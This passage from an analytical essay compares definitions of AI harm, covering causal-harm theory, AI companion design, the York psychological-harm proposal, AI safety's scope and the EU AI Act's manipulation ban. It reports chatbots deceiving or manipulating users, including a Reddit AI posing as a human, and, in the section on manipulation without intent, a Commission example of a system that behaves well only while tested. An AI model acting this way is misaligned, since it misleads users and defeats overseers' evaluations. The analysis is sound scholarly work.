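Philosophers have long had counterexamples to such comparisons. In one, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so a simple comparison implies that Batman harmed him, although most people would say Batman merely failed to benefit him.

Whether Batman harms Robin by not giving him golf clubs depends on the default. If Robin had no reason to expect clubs, the default is that he gets none, and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received a new set every season, the default is that he gets one, so withholding it harms him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) makes the same point with a waiter who gets no tip, which is a harm in the United States but not in European countries where nobody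 expects one. By the same reasoning, a bank that offers no chatbot does not harm customers who would have chosen better with one, unless it had promised them one.

Pre-emption is a harder case for the formula. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the basic formula gives the heart attack a harm of zero. In a competitive market, somebody else is often ready to do the same damage, so a company could use this excuse for a chatbot that sells a man a worthless savings product a minute before a salesman would have.

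Beckers and colleagues deal with pre-emption through actual causation, a way of identifying what caused a particular event. The usual test is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause, but they also let the analyst hold other facts fixed as they really were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If she holds that fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, if she holds fixed that the salesman sold the man nothing and removes the chatbot, the man avoids his loss, so the chatbot caused it.

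On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The utility of the outcome is below a default utility, meaning a level that the person could reasonably expect.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues add a category of "strict harm", which also requires that the alternative would not in fact have led to a worse outcome than the actual one. For example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the software steers into the safety fence and injures the driver, Bob, less badly than a collision would have. If the only options were the fence and the collision, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says that the car should have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If he is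 right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute, but their definition shows that it is about which options the car had.

### What the default utility leaves out

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern turn this into a number by subtracting the actual utility from the default utility or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. They again count negative results as zero. If there are several alternatives, they use the one that gives the largest harm.

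The default utility works as a threshold. In the deceptive chatbot example, suppose the leaflet is the only alternative. If customers are entitled to a good product and an honest adviser, the default utility is 1.3 and the harm is 0.34, as before. If they are entitled only to the equivalent of a good product, the default utility is 1. The harm then falls to 0.19, because the 40 people who would have chosen well either way get all they are entitled to and the lie does not harm them.

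The two teams also disagree about the medical example. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with both the other treatment and no treatment, and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. They object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default should change when a doctor has a duty to treat. If treatment 1 is the default, withholding it harms the 30 patients in 100 whom it would have saved. They also think it odd to call treatment 1 harmful when no patient does worse on it than with no treatment.

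Their best counterexample involves a drowning soldier. His officer could swim out to rescue him, but an enemy sniper would then shoot the soldier. The officer stays on the bank, and a second sniper shoots the soldier instead. The officer could not have saved him. But if the analyst holds fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so on Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed the soldier. It even counts as strict harm, since the soldier would have died either way.

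Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by letting the analyst follow only some of the causal paths from an action to its result. She can ask what the chatbot did to the man directly, ignoring that it also kept the salesman away. This gives the right answer for the soldier, but only because she decides which paths matter. Beckers and colleagues object that she can pick the paths that give the result she wants. The objection is fair, but their own definition leaves the analyst just as free to choose the default utility and the list of options. They accept that reasonable people will disagree about defaults and offer no general method for choosing one.

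Analysts who change the default between comparisons can also rank options in a circle. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) compare three hypothetical options for tuberculosis patients by counting how many patients each option leaves worse off than another. Strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment, and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones, yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. The count ignores how much worse off each patient is. Richens and colleagues' formula avoids the circle if the analyst keeps one default throughout, because each option then gets a single score.

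### Comparing AI companions with better ones

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparative idea to chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. It uses two baselines, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. A companion harms people if they are worse off overall than they would have been in either world. The possible harms include deception, reduced autonomy, lower emotional well-being and death.

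They then compare individual design traits with realistic alternatives. Some companions act jealous when a user mentions other people, which could lead him to see less of his friends. A better design would tell him to enjoy his evening out. Some also express fear or suffering, so users feel obliged to protect them. The alternative is a companion that says it feels no distress when offline. A company that may shut down its product could set up insurance to keep the servers running, or commit to releasing the code.

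The fourth trait is that an AI companion never has to leave. Comparing this with human relationships is inconclusive, because human relationships often end in grief. Knox and colleagues therefore compare such a companion with one that gradually becomes more independent or brings its story to a close, and argue that one viable alternative is enough to establish harm.

That rule makes it easier to claim harm. Suppose a lonely man is happier with a jealous AI companion than he was with none, but would be happier still with a supportive one. Knox and colleagues would count this as harm, although they also say that failing to benefit someone is not harm. To reconcile the two claims, they would have to show that he was entitled to the better design, as the caddy was entitled to his clubs.

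Knox and colleagues do not quantify these harms, and they present most of their causal claims as hypotheses. A company could test the hypothesis about jealousy by randomly giving new users a jealous or a supportive version of its AI and recording how often they saw their friends over the following months.

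## A proposal to add psychological harm and stop there

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes that engineers who work on AI should count psychological harm alongside physical harm, and leave AI's wider effects on society to other fields. All ten researchers, including Habli, work at the University of York, in departments that range from computer science to law.

They argue that looking only for physical harm made sense when safety engineering spread through the nuclear and aviation industries between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most systems then followed fixed rules, did one job and had few connections to one another, which limited the kinds of harm they could do. But a chatbot talks to huge numbers of people about almost anything, and its developers cannot fully predict what it will produce.

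Engineers already pay some attention to mental strain. For example, they simplify cockpit displays because a pilot with too much to read reacts more slowly, but their aim is to prevent a crash. Fearnley and colleagues want mental strain to count as harm in its own right, and they want emotional effects to count too.

### Why they leave out systemic harm

Many people who find the engineering definition too narrow want a much broader one. The UK government's AI Safety Institute listed a system's influence on democracy and its part in systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. Fearnley and colleagues think this asks too much of safety engineers, who have to identify each risk, analyse its causes and likelihood, and evaluate whether it is acceptable.

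Suppose an engineer had to do this for a chatbot's effect on public trust in elections. The effect might take ten years to appear, and it would depend on what politicians and newspapers did in the meantime and on how many other chatbots people used. She could not find the effect by testing the chatbot's answers.

Fearnley and colleagues also worry that safety engineering would lose its identity. They quote the technology journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, also had to prevent discrimination at work and look after people who had lost their jobs.

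The practical objection is convincing for elections but weaker for discrimination, which the proposal also classes as systemic. A tester can send a hiring program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and count how often the program treats them differently. This would measure the sexism that the program adds to the labour market, though not how much there is in the whole market.

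### Social media as the precedent

Psychological harm seems more manageable to Fearnley and colleagues, partly because lawmakers have already had to deal with it on social media. They cite research linking the platforms to depression, addiction and disordered eating, and describe the laws that followed. Section 234 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines harm as "physical or psychological harm". This includes cumulative harm from content a person encounters repeatedly, a provision that would suit chatbots well, and harm that people do to themselves or others because of content. Australia went further in 2024 with a law banning children under 16 from social media.

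These laws show that a legislature can write psychological harm into a statute, but not that anyone can measure it. Fearnley and colleagues acknowledge that many of the laws do not define psychological harm precisely. Several of the studies they cite report associations, which leave open whether the platforms caused the symptoms.

Parliament also set the bar higher in places than Fearnley and colleagues do. One test for whether the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers a service is whether there is "a material risk of significant harm" to people in the UK. For content harmful to children that the Act does not specifically name, the threshold, according to the law firm Bristows, is a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of them. Fearnley and colleagues also cite the Act's offence of false communication, which a person commits by sending a message she knows to be false, intending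 to cause "non-trivial" harm. That offence is in a part of the Act that section 234 does not apply to, and someone who lies without meaning to harm anybody does not commit it.

### A low threshold for distress

Fearnley and colleagues describe three ways AI causes psychological harm. One is toxic content, meaning abusive, offensive or dangerous material. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot answered a user's question about American households by calling the user a waste of resources and adding "Please die." In tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts on the subject.

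The second is manipulation, and the third is burnout. They illustrate burnout with Dora, an automated assistant that talks to British patients by telephone. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner.

The proposal defines psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. The threshold is deliberately low, so passing frustration, sadness or anger counts, as does a new or worsened mental illness. The stated reason is that a higher threshold, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis, would fail to reflect what users experience.

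Fearnley and colleagues argue that a chatbot isn't unsafe just because it annoys somebody, as every chatbot does. They consider a system safe if the risk of harm is acceptable, so a chatbot that often irritates people but hardly ever does anything worse may well count as safe. Engineers already treat minor injuries such as bruises this way.

The reply is sound, but it makes nearly everything depend on how somebody rates the severity of the distress. Fearnley and colleagues point to better tools for assessing psychological distress, but they do not say how an engineer should weigh a thousand frustrated users against one who is depressed, or what rate of either would be acceptable.

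Distress is also a poor guide to whether the software did something wrong. A chatbot that truthfully tells a man his business plan will fail upsets him more than one that flatters him. If distress is the measure, the honest chatbot does more harm at first, although the flattered man may be upset later when his business fails.

### A bow-tie diagram for toxic output

Fearnley and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram to show that existing methods can handle psychological harm. The engineer writes an undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. She then adds preventive controls between the causes and the event to stop it from happening, and reactive controls between the event and its consequences to limit the damage.

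The middle column of this table gives their examples for toxic output. The right-hand column is an invented example for false information.

| Part of the diagram | Toxic output | False information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Developers monitor the system too little | Developers train the system on unreliable sources |
| Preventive control | More adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad output | Checking sample answers against a reference work |
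| Event | The chatbot produces toxic content | The chatbot gives a user a false account of a news event |
| Reactive control | A limit on how much a user can interact with the chatbot | A correction sent to the user |
| Consequence | Minor or major psychological harm | A false belief |

Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot how to lose weight and it advises her to starve herself. Testers posing as such a teenager before release might have caught the problem. If they missed it, a message limit would at least keep the conversation from going on all night, although it would not undo the advice she had already read. In fuller versions of the diagram, the engineer also records what could make each control fail.

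The diagram is a reasonable way to organize the work, but it contains no probabilities, so someone still has to find out how often toxic output leads to major rather than minor harm. The method works equally well for false information until the last row, where the consequence is not a form of distress. The analysis therefore leaves out deception because of how it defines harm, not because of a limit in the method.

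Engineers have started to apply the same idea elsewhere. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes safety assurance as covering physical harm, environmental harm and "increasingly some psychological harm". *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) adapts Leveson's STPA method for self-driving vehicles. The analyst starts from psychological losses and rates each scenario that could lead to one. The rating is called a PsySIL, a name that resembles the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508.

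### Measuring what the chatbot does

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a paper from Microsoft, that a company cannot directly monitor psychological harm, because the harm may build up over many conversations and depends on circumstances in the user's life that the company does not know about. Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harm for similar reasons: it develops slowly, depends on outside factors, and is not revealed by tests of a model's output. The difference between the two kinds of harm is therefore one of degree, though one person's distress is still much easier to study than a nation's trust in elections, since researchers can ask the person how they feel.

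Akpinar and colleagues measure the chatbot's behaviour instead. They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, including claims to have emotions or a human life story, promises to always agree with the user, and suggestions that the chatbot is better than human company. They then built a two-stage detector. A classifier that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a large language model judges only those.

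Akpinar and colleagues tested the detector on replies that a human annotator had labelled. On average across the eight behaviours, 86% of its flags were correct, and it found 76% of the cases. It was weakest at recognizing claims to have emotions. They stress that a flag is not evidence that anyone was harmed.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) uses real cases to simulate users whose condition worsens from early warning signs to a crisis, and examines how four language models respond.

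This approach would work at least as well for deception as for distress. The physics teacher's story on Reddit fits the Microsoft definition of claiming human experience, and a detector could flag it without anyone knowing how the woman who read it felt. Akpinar and colleagues count such claims only as risk factors for psychological harm, but an engineer who considers deception a harm in itself could use the same detector.

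### The contented user of a deceptive chatbot

Under the York definition, the Reddit account did not harm the woman who changed her mind about teachers' pay, because she felt no distress. The forum members who were angry when they learned of the experiment were harmed, since even passing anger meets the threshold. The moderators' announcement caused that anger, so a researcher who wanted only to minimize distress would have had a reason to keep the experiment secret.

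Fearnley and colleagues give manipulation more attention, but only as a source of distress. They describe software that keeps people watching a long series of videos because they have already spent so much time on it, and they cite a lawsuit alleging that a Character.AI chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old boy's suicide. They also cite the European Union AI Act's ban on manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm, using the wording of a 2021 draft.

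Under this proposal, a companion app that makes its user feel guilty for saying goodbye would count as harmful, because guilt is a form of distress. The proposal would not cover an app that exploited a user's loneliness so skilfully that the user enjoyed every minute. Manipulation could lead to an outcome harm, but being manipulated would not itself be a process harm.

They are less consistent about epistemic degradation. They exclude the spread of misinformation because they class it as systemic, but they list "cognitive atrophy" among the psychological harms that engineers should look for. Someone can lose the ability to judge evidence without feeling any distress, and may even enjoy having less to think about. To include this loss, they would have to widen their definition to cover damage to a person's abilities.

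Loss of autonomy raises a similar problem. Fearnley and colleagues classify the erosion of "mental autonomy" as a systemic harm, and they describe systemic harms as reaching beyond individuals to communities and social structures. But an assistant that chooses one man's doctor and insurance without showing him the alternatives affects only him. If he is happy with the results, the effect is neither systemic nor distressing, so it fits neither category.

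This gap arises because "psychological" describes the kind of effect, whereas "systemic" describes its reach. Some sources that Fearnley and colleagues cite on systemic harm include effects on individuals. One taxonomy lists loss of agency as an interpersonal harm, and another includes the risk that misinformation could give a user false beliefs that interfere with her autonomy. Fearnley and colleagues object that systemic harms are too large and too slow to analyse, but this objection does not apply to cases like these.

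One practical advantage of the definition is that people usually notice distress, so a company can ask its users about it. The woman on Reddit, by contrast, could not have reported a deception she never discovered.

### How much "AI safety" should cover

Whether these effects belong under safety is part of a wider argument over what "AI safety" means. Before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, urged the government to adopt an "expansive" definition in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). The institute expected that everyday harms and threats to human existence would require the same institutions. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) argued that a purely technical approach was inadequate, and that making AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

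In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), the philosopher John Tasioulas said that the declaration governments signed at the summit had stretched "safety" to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and colleagues quote this to support their own caution. But Tasioulas also hoped that this breadth amounted to an admission that the earlier focus on existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, had been too restrictive. On the same page, his colleague Brent Mittelstadt complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism.

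A broad list can also be too vague to act on. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* points out that the signatories listed privacy separately from human rights and fairness separately from ethics, and did not say which values should come first.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, try to explain how the meaning of "safety" expanded. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. A concept creeps vertically when people apply it to milder cases, and horizontally when they apply it to new kinds of cases. Bullying, for instance, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It crept vertically when people began to include single or unintended acts, and horizontally when they began to include adults at work.

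Fearnley and Habli find that AI safety has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include milder effects on mental wellbeing. They start from the engineering definition, which they read as already covering severe psychological injury such as trauma. By that standard, the low threshold in *Risk of What?*, a paper they helped write, is an example of vertical creep.

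They do not say whether the creep is good or bad overall. It encourages companies to look for more kinds of risk and consider how these interact. It could also improve safety cases, because a company would have to state which harms it had considered. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On the other hand, researchers have split into factions over what the field is for, and if everything is a safety issue, the word "safety" no longer helps anyone decide what to do. A company can also more easily present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety.

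In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad view that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They want a definition that explains what unites the field and helps reduce harm, and they think a narrower one does worse on both counts. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data, so it makes little sense to give the two problems to separate fields. A field that admitted only engineering methods would also exclude useful work, such as philosophical research on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.

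Tasioulas's complaint does not fully apply to this definition, because the definition leaves out some important values. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on who may legitimately hold power, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish, unless that research also aims to reduce harm.

They disagree with the York group less than it may seem. A research field can include the study of democracy even if no engineer has to estimate a chatbot's effect on democracy before its release. Their definition also does not settle whether the woman on Reddit suffered harm. They note that safety research generally assumes that the outcome in question is harmful and that someone could measure whether it occurs. Both assumptions are in dispute for deception that causes no distress.

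### Safe AI and ethical AI

Fearnley and colleagues suggest distinguishing "safe AI" from "ethical AI" by the kinds of harm each addresses. Safe AI keeps physical and psychological harm to an acceptable level, while ethical AI must also deal with social, moral, cultural, political and economic harms. They call safe systems a subset of ethical ones, but if a system has to be safe to be ethical, as their account implies, then ethical systems are a subset of safe ones. A chatbot that deceives its users without upsetting them, for example, could be safe but not ethical.

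The division has some advantages. Engineers can set clearer safety tests if they do not have to test for justice too, and a company can say openly when the two conflict. The division also roughly matches how researchers already work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that ethics papers concentrate on bias, fairness and effects on society, while safety papers concentrate on catastrophic risks and technical failures. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather combine the two fields, and they think AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams.

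Whether a harm is labeled a safety problem or an ethical one matters because safety problems often get a response that ethical ones do not. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI research treats race, adopts the narrow definition found in leading developers' safety frameworks because that definition "governs which risks trigger action". Under this definition, most research on social bias in language models counts as ethics.

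The British government narrowed its use of the word "safety" a month after the York draft. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the change.

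In the letter, which he sent ten days after announcing the change, Kyle named other programmes in his department that were working on bias. This is close to the division of labour that Fearnley and colleagues recommend, and it can work if the other programmes have enough money and authority. The letter mentions no programme for people whom a chatbot deceives but does not defraud.

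## The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union (EU) has banned AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Unlike the York group, the EU counts financial loss as a harm. It does not count passing distress or a deception that leads to no further harm.

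The Act leaves most of the ban's key terms undefined. The fullest explanation of them is in the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which set out how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets each ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved the text on 4 February 2025, but heise online's *AI Act in practice* reported at the time that formal adoption had to wait for translations. All the language versions have been available since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator's summary lists the same conditions for the manipulation ban as the February text.

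### The change from the 2021 draft

The Commission's 2021 draft was narrower in most ways. It covered only "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", and only if someone used them to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause "physical or psychological harm". Boucher quoted this wording in a blog post, asked what "beyond a person's consciousness" meant, and suspected that nobody could enforce it.

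*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, traces how the ban changed after the European Parliament proposed amendments. The final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. Parliament also added financial and economic harm. The phrase "significant harm" replaced "physical or psychological harm" in the Act.

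The ban therefore covers more kinds of harm than the draft did, but only if they are serious. If a chatbot cheats a man out of his savings without causing him physical or psychological harm, the final text covers him, though the draft would not have. If it manipulates him into a quarrel that upsets him for an evening, the draft might have covered him, but the final text does not. Neither version covers a false belief that does him no further harm.

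### Four conditions and a causal link

The ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision that person would not otherwise have taken.
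4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition is easy to meet because it covers the companies that supply a system (providers) and those that use it in their work (deployers), and it includes free apps as well as paid ones.

For the second condition, the European Commission gives examples of each type of technique. A subliminal technique might be an image that flashes past in a video too quickly for the viewer to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or weaknesses, for instance through messages tailored to one person's data. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A technique can meet this condition even if the victim is aware of the influence. For example, the companion app that reproaches its user at every goodbye could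 meet it if the user sees what the app is doing but cannot resist it.

The third condition excludes minor influence. A regulator normally judges whether it is met by considering how an average member of the targeted group would react. That test works badly for a chatbot that says something different to every user, so the regulator may also look at the effect on a particular person.

Finally, the technique must plausibly lead to the decision, and the decision to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum treats this causal link as a fifth condition. The condition is not met if the harm comes from outside the system and the company could not have foreseen it. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in his personal life. In practice, the cause of the harm will be hard to establish, because many people turn to a companion app when they are already unhappy.

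A regulator can act before anyone is hurt if harm is reasonably likely. The Act follows the logic of product safety, in which an inspector can order a guard for a blade that has not yet cut anyone.

### Manipulation without intent

Despite the word "purposefully", no person has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission points out that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate manipulative answers highly during training. It also gives the example of a system that detects when someone is testing it, behaves well until the test ends, and then resumes its earlier behaviour. The ban may apply to such a system if significant harm is reasonably likely.

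The Commission's main example of unintended harm is a wellbeing chatbot. Its provider wants it to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise too hard, without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some of them to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, the chatbot falls under the ban.

A company cannot defend itself by saying that it meant well. However, the ban does not cover manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

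The Commission is similarly lenient about hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model produces by mistake. It says a system that hallucinates incidentally "may not be considered" to use deceptive techniques, especially if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The Commission assumes here that the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive purposes such as health, education or elections.

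The Commission's distinction is about whether the company is to blame, and it makes little difference to the user. Someone who believes an invented news story is equally wrong whether the chatbot made it up by accident or had learned that such stories keep people talking. If deception means causing a false belief by presenting false information, both chatbots deceived the user.

### How significant the harm must be

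The European Commission names physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and says wider harms to society may compound them. Physical harm includes damage to property. Psychological harm means adverse effects on mental health or emotional wellbeing, which the Commission admits are harder to measure.

To decide whether a harm is significant, a regulator should consider:

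- how severe it is
- the context, and whether effects build up over time
- how many people it affects, and how intensely
- whether those people are especially vulnerable, as children are
- how long it lasts, and whether it is reversible.

The Commission says that bruises and temporary discomfort will not normally be enough for the ban to apply. This threshold is much higher than those in the definitions of harm considered so far. A bruise is harm under Guide 51, and even passing anger is harm under the York proposal.

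The five factors come with no scale or figures, and they can conflict. Suppose a chatbot tricks a million people into paying €2 each for a worthless service, earning its operator €2 million. The number of victims suggests that the harm is significant, but the Commission also says that the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". On that reading, the ban probably does not apply.

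Two examples of companion apps show how the Commission interprets the ban. The ban could cover an app that uses emotional cues to make its users dependent on it and encourages behaviour like addiction, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. It does not cover an app with a humanlike design that makes it more appealing and increases its use, if the app is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

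The Commission's interpretation mentions dependency, so it may cover a case that the York definition misses. A lonely man who enjoys every minute with a manipulative AI companion feels no distress, but he may have become dependent on it in a way that damages his health or finances. The Commission says that this part of the Act can cover the exploitation of loneliness.

### Autonomy as a reason for the ban

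The European Commission states that the ban is meant to protect "individual autonomy and well-being" from practices that subvert people's free choices, but its list of harms does not include loss of autonomy. The third condition already requires that the manipulated person lose some autonomy, and the fourth requires that they suffer some other harm. If loss of autonomy also counted as the significant harm, the fourth condition would add almost nothing.

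In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission reasons that the health benefits outweigh the discomfort and stress people feel, so the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm and the ban does not apply. It adds that there are no hidden attempts to influence decisions "beyond promoting healthy habits". But someone who wants to decide for himself whether to smoke would object to a hidden attempt to promote healthy habits. The smoking example doesn't mention people agreeing to the techniques, whereas in another example, an app tells people that it uses subliminal techniques to teach them a language, and they agree to it.

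The ban requires both a process harm, which lies in how someone was influenced, and an outcome harm, as the earlier sections use those terms.

### One chatbot, two results

An invented example shows why the last condition matters. On a messaging service, a company runs a chatbot that poses as Karl, a retired bank clerk. Over several weeks, the chatbot becomes friendly with Hannah, who is 45 and thinks Karl is human.

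In the first version, Karl tells Hannah that he has doubled his money in a fund and shows her returns that he invented. She invests €40,000, nearly everything she has, and loses it. In the second version, Karl tells her that a wealth tax forced his neighbours to sell their home, but the neighbours do not exist. Hannah used to support such a tax and now opposes it.

| Condition | Hannah loses her savings | Hannah changes her mind about the tax |
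| --- | --- | --- |
| AI system on the market or in use | Met | Met |
| Deceptive technique | Met: false identity, invented returns | Met: false identity, invented neighbours |
| Distorted decision | Met: she invests | Doubtful if she only thinks differently, plausible if she also votes differently |
| Significant harm | Met: financial loss | Probably not met |
| Causal link | Met: the lies led to the investment, and the investment to the loss | The lies changed her mind, but there is no harm for the link to reach |

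The third row is uncertain because the Act requires a decision, and an opinion may not count as one. The Commission says the impairment can concern how people form their opinions and beliefs, which helps Hannah a little.

Even if she then votes for a different party, the fourth condition, significant harm, may not be met, because her vote costs her no money and does not damage her health. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly thinks that political targeting based on automated profiling could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm.

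If Karl had spoken to a million voters, a regulator who wanted to apply the ban anyway could argue that he had harmed the electorate as a group. The Commission names elections among the contexts in which false information is likely to have serious consequences, and it says regulators should consider systemic and indirect effects. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, an article about AI and disinformation, calls the notion of significant harm ambiguous, and a court could take either side. But the Commission treats harm to society as compounding harm to individuals, so the narrower reading fits its guidelines better. The answer would change if Karl's stories were likely to drive people to violence, because then somebody would suffer physical harm.

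Other rules cover part of the second version. Under Article 50 of the Act, a provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, even if not knowing would do them no harm. If Karl's messages counted as political advertising, the company would also have to disclose that and get Hannah's explicit consent before using her personal data to target her. However, the company could comply with both rules and still have a chatbot, labelled as AI, tell her about neighbours who never existed.

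### Consumer law and the likely purchase

EU consumer law has a lower threshold for prohibiting a practice than the AI Act does. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer make a buying decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission notes that the AI Act's significance threshold "is not present in consumer protection law".

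Suppose a shop's chatbot says only one coat is left when the warehouse holds hundreds. A customer hurries to buy the coat for €80 and is happy with it. This is clearly not significant harm, so the AI Act's ban does not apply. The shop has probably still broken the Directive, because a false claim of scarcity is likely to rush an average shopper into buying.

The authority also does not have to prove that this particular customer would have waited. It therefore avoids the bank's problem in the savings example, where the bank could not find out which customers would have chosen differently with a leaflet. A court or authority judges how a reasonably well-informed and observant person would typically react. This is not a statistical test, but the court or authority may use behavioural research. The Court of Justice has also held that accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents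 it in a way that distorts the decision.

The Directive can do without a harm threshold partly because it covers only business practices that affect consumers' decisions about transactions. Hannah's opinion of the wealth tax is not such a decision, so EU law protects her less from lies about the tax than from lies about a coat she might buy.

The Digital Services Act similarly prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces to mislead or coerce users. The Commission considers such designs manipulative or deceptive under the AI Act too, but only when they are likely to cause significant harm.

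### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable models meet their duties under the AI Act. It deals with what a model could do rather than what happened to a particular user. Harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

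The code describes this risk as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Because this includes beliefs, the developer of the model behind Karl would have to consider whether someone could use it to mislead an electorate about a tax. What happened to Hannah alone would be too small to count as this risk.

The developer assesses the risk in advance and decides whether it is acceptable, so no one has to prove that harm has occurred. The York group thought this kind of analysis was too much to ask of safety engineers. The code does not ban any kind of manipulation, and it leaves a great deal to the developer, who chooses most of the tests and proposes the level of risk at which to stop.

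### The nudification ban and consent

On 2 December 2026, a new ban in Article 5 began to apply to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The ban, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material.

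Neither provision requires proof of harm. For images of adults, the requirement is a lack of consent instead. A woman whose colleague makes such a picture and never shows it to anyone has the same protection as one whose picture circulates around the office. This is close to Ripstein's view that a stranger who naps in someone's bed wrongs them by using what is theirs without permission.

The legislators limited the ban by other means. A provider breaks it if the system is intended to make such images. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users could foreseeably and repeatedly make the images without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks it only by using the system to make them. The ban covers an edit only if it increases the exposure of intimate parts or changes the nature of the sexual activity shown.

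The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a version of the new bans to the package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The Commission's proposal had not included them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained that the legislators had rushed the bans and used the wrong procedure, since the Act already had one for reviewing its list of prohibitions.

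Article 5 also bans employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Like the new ban, this one does not require proof of harm.

### Arguments over the threshold

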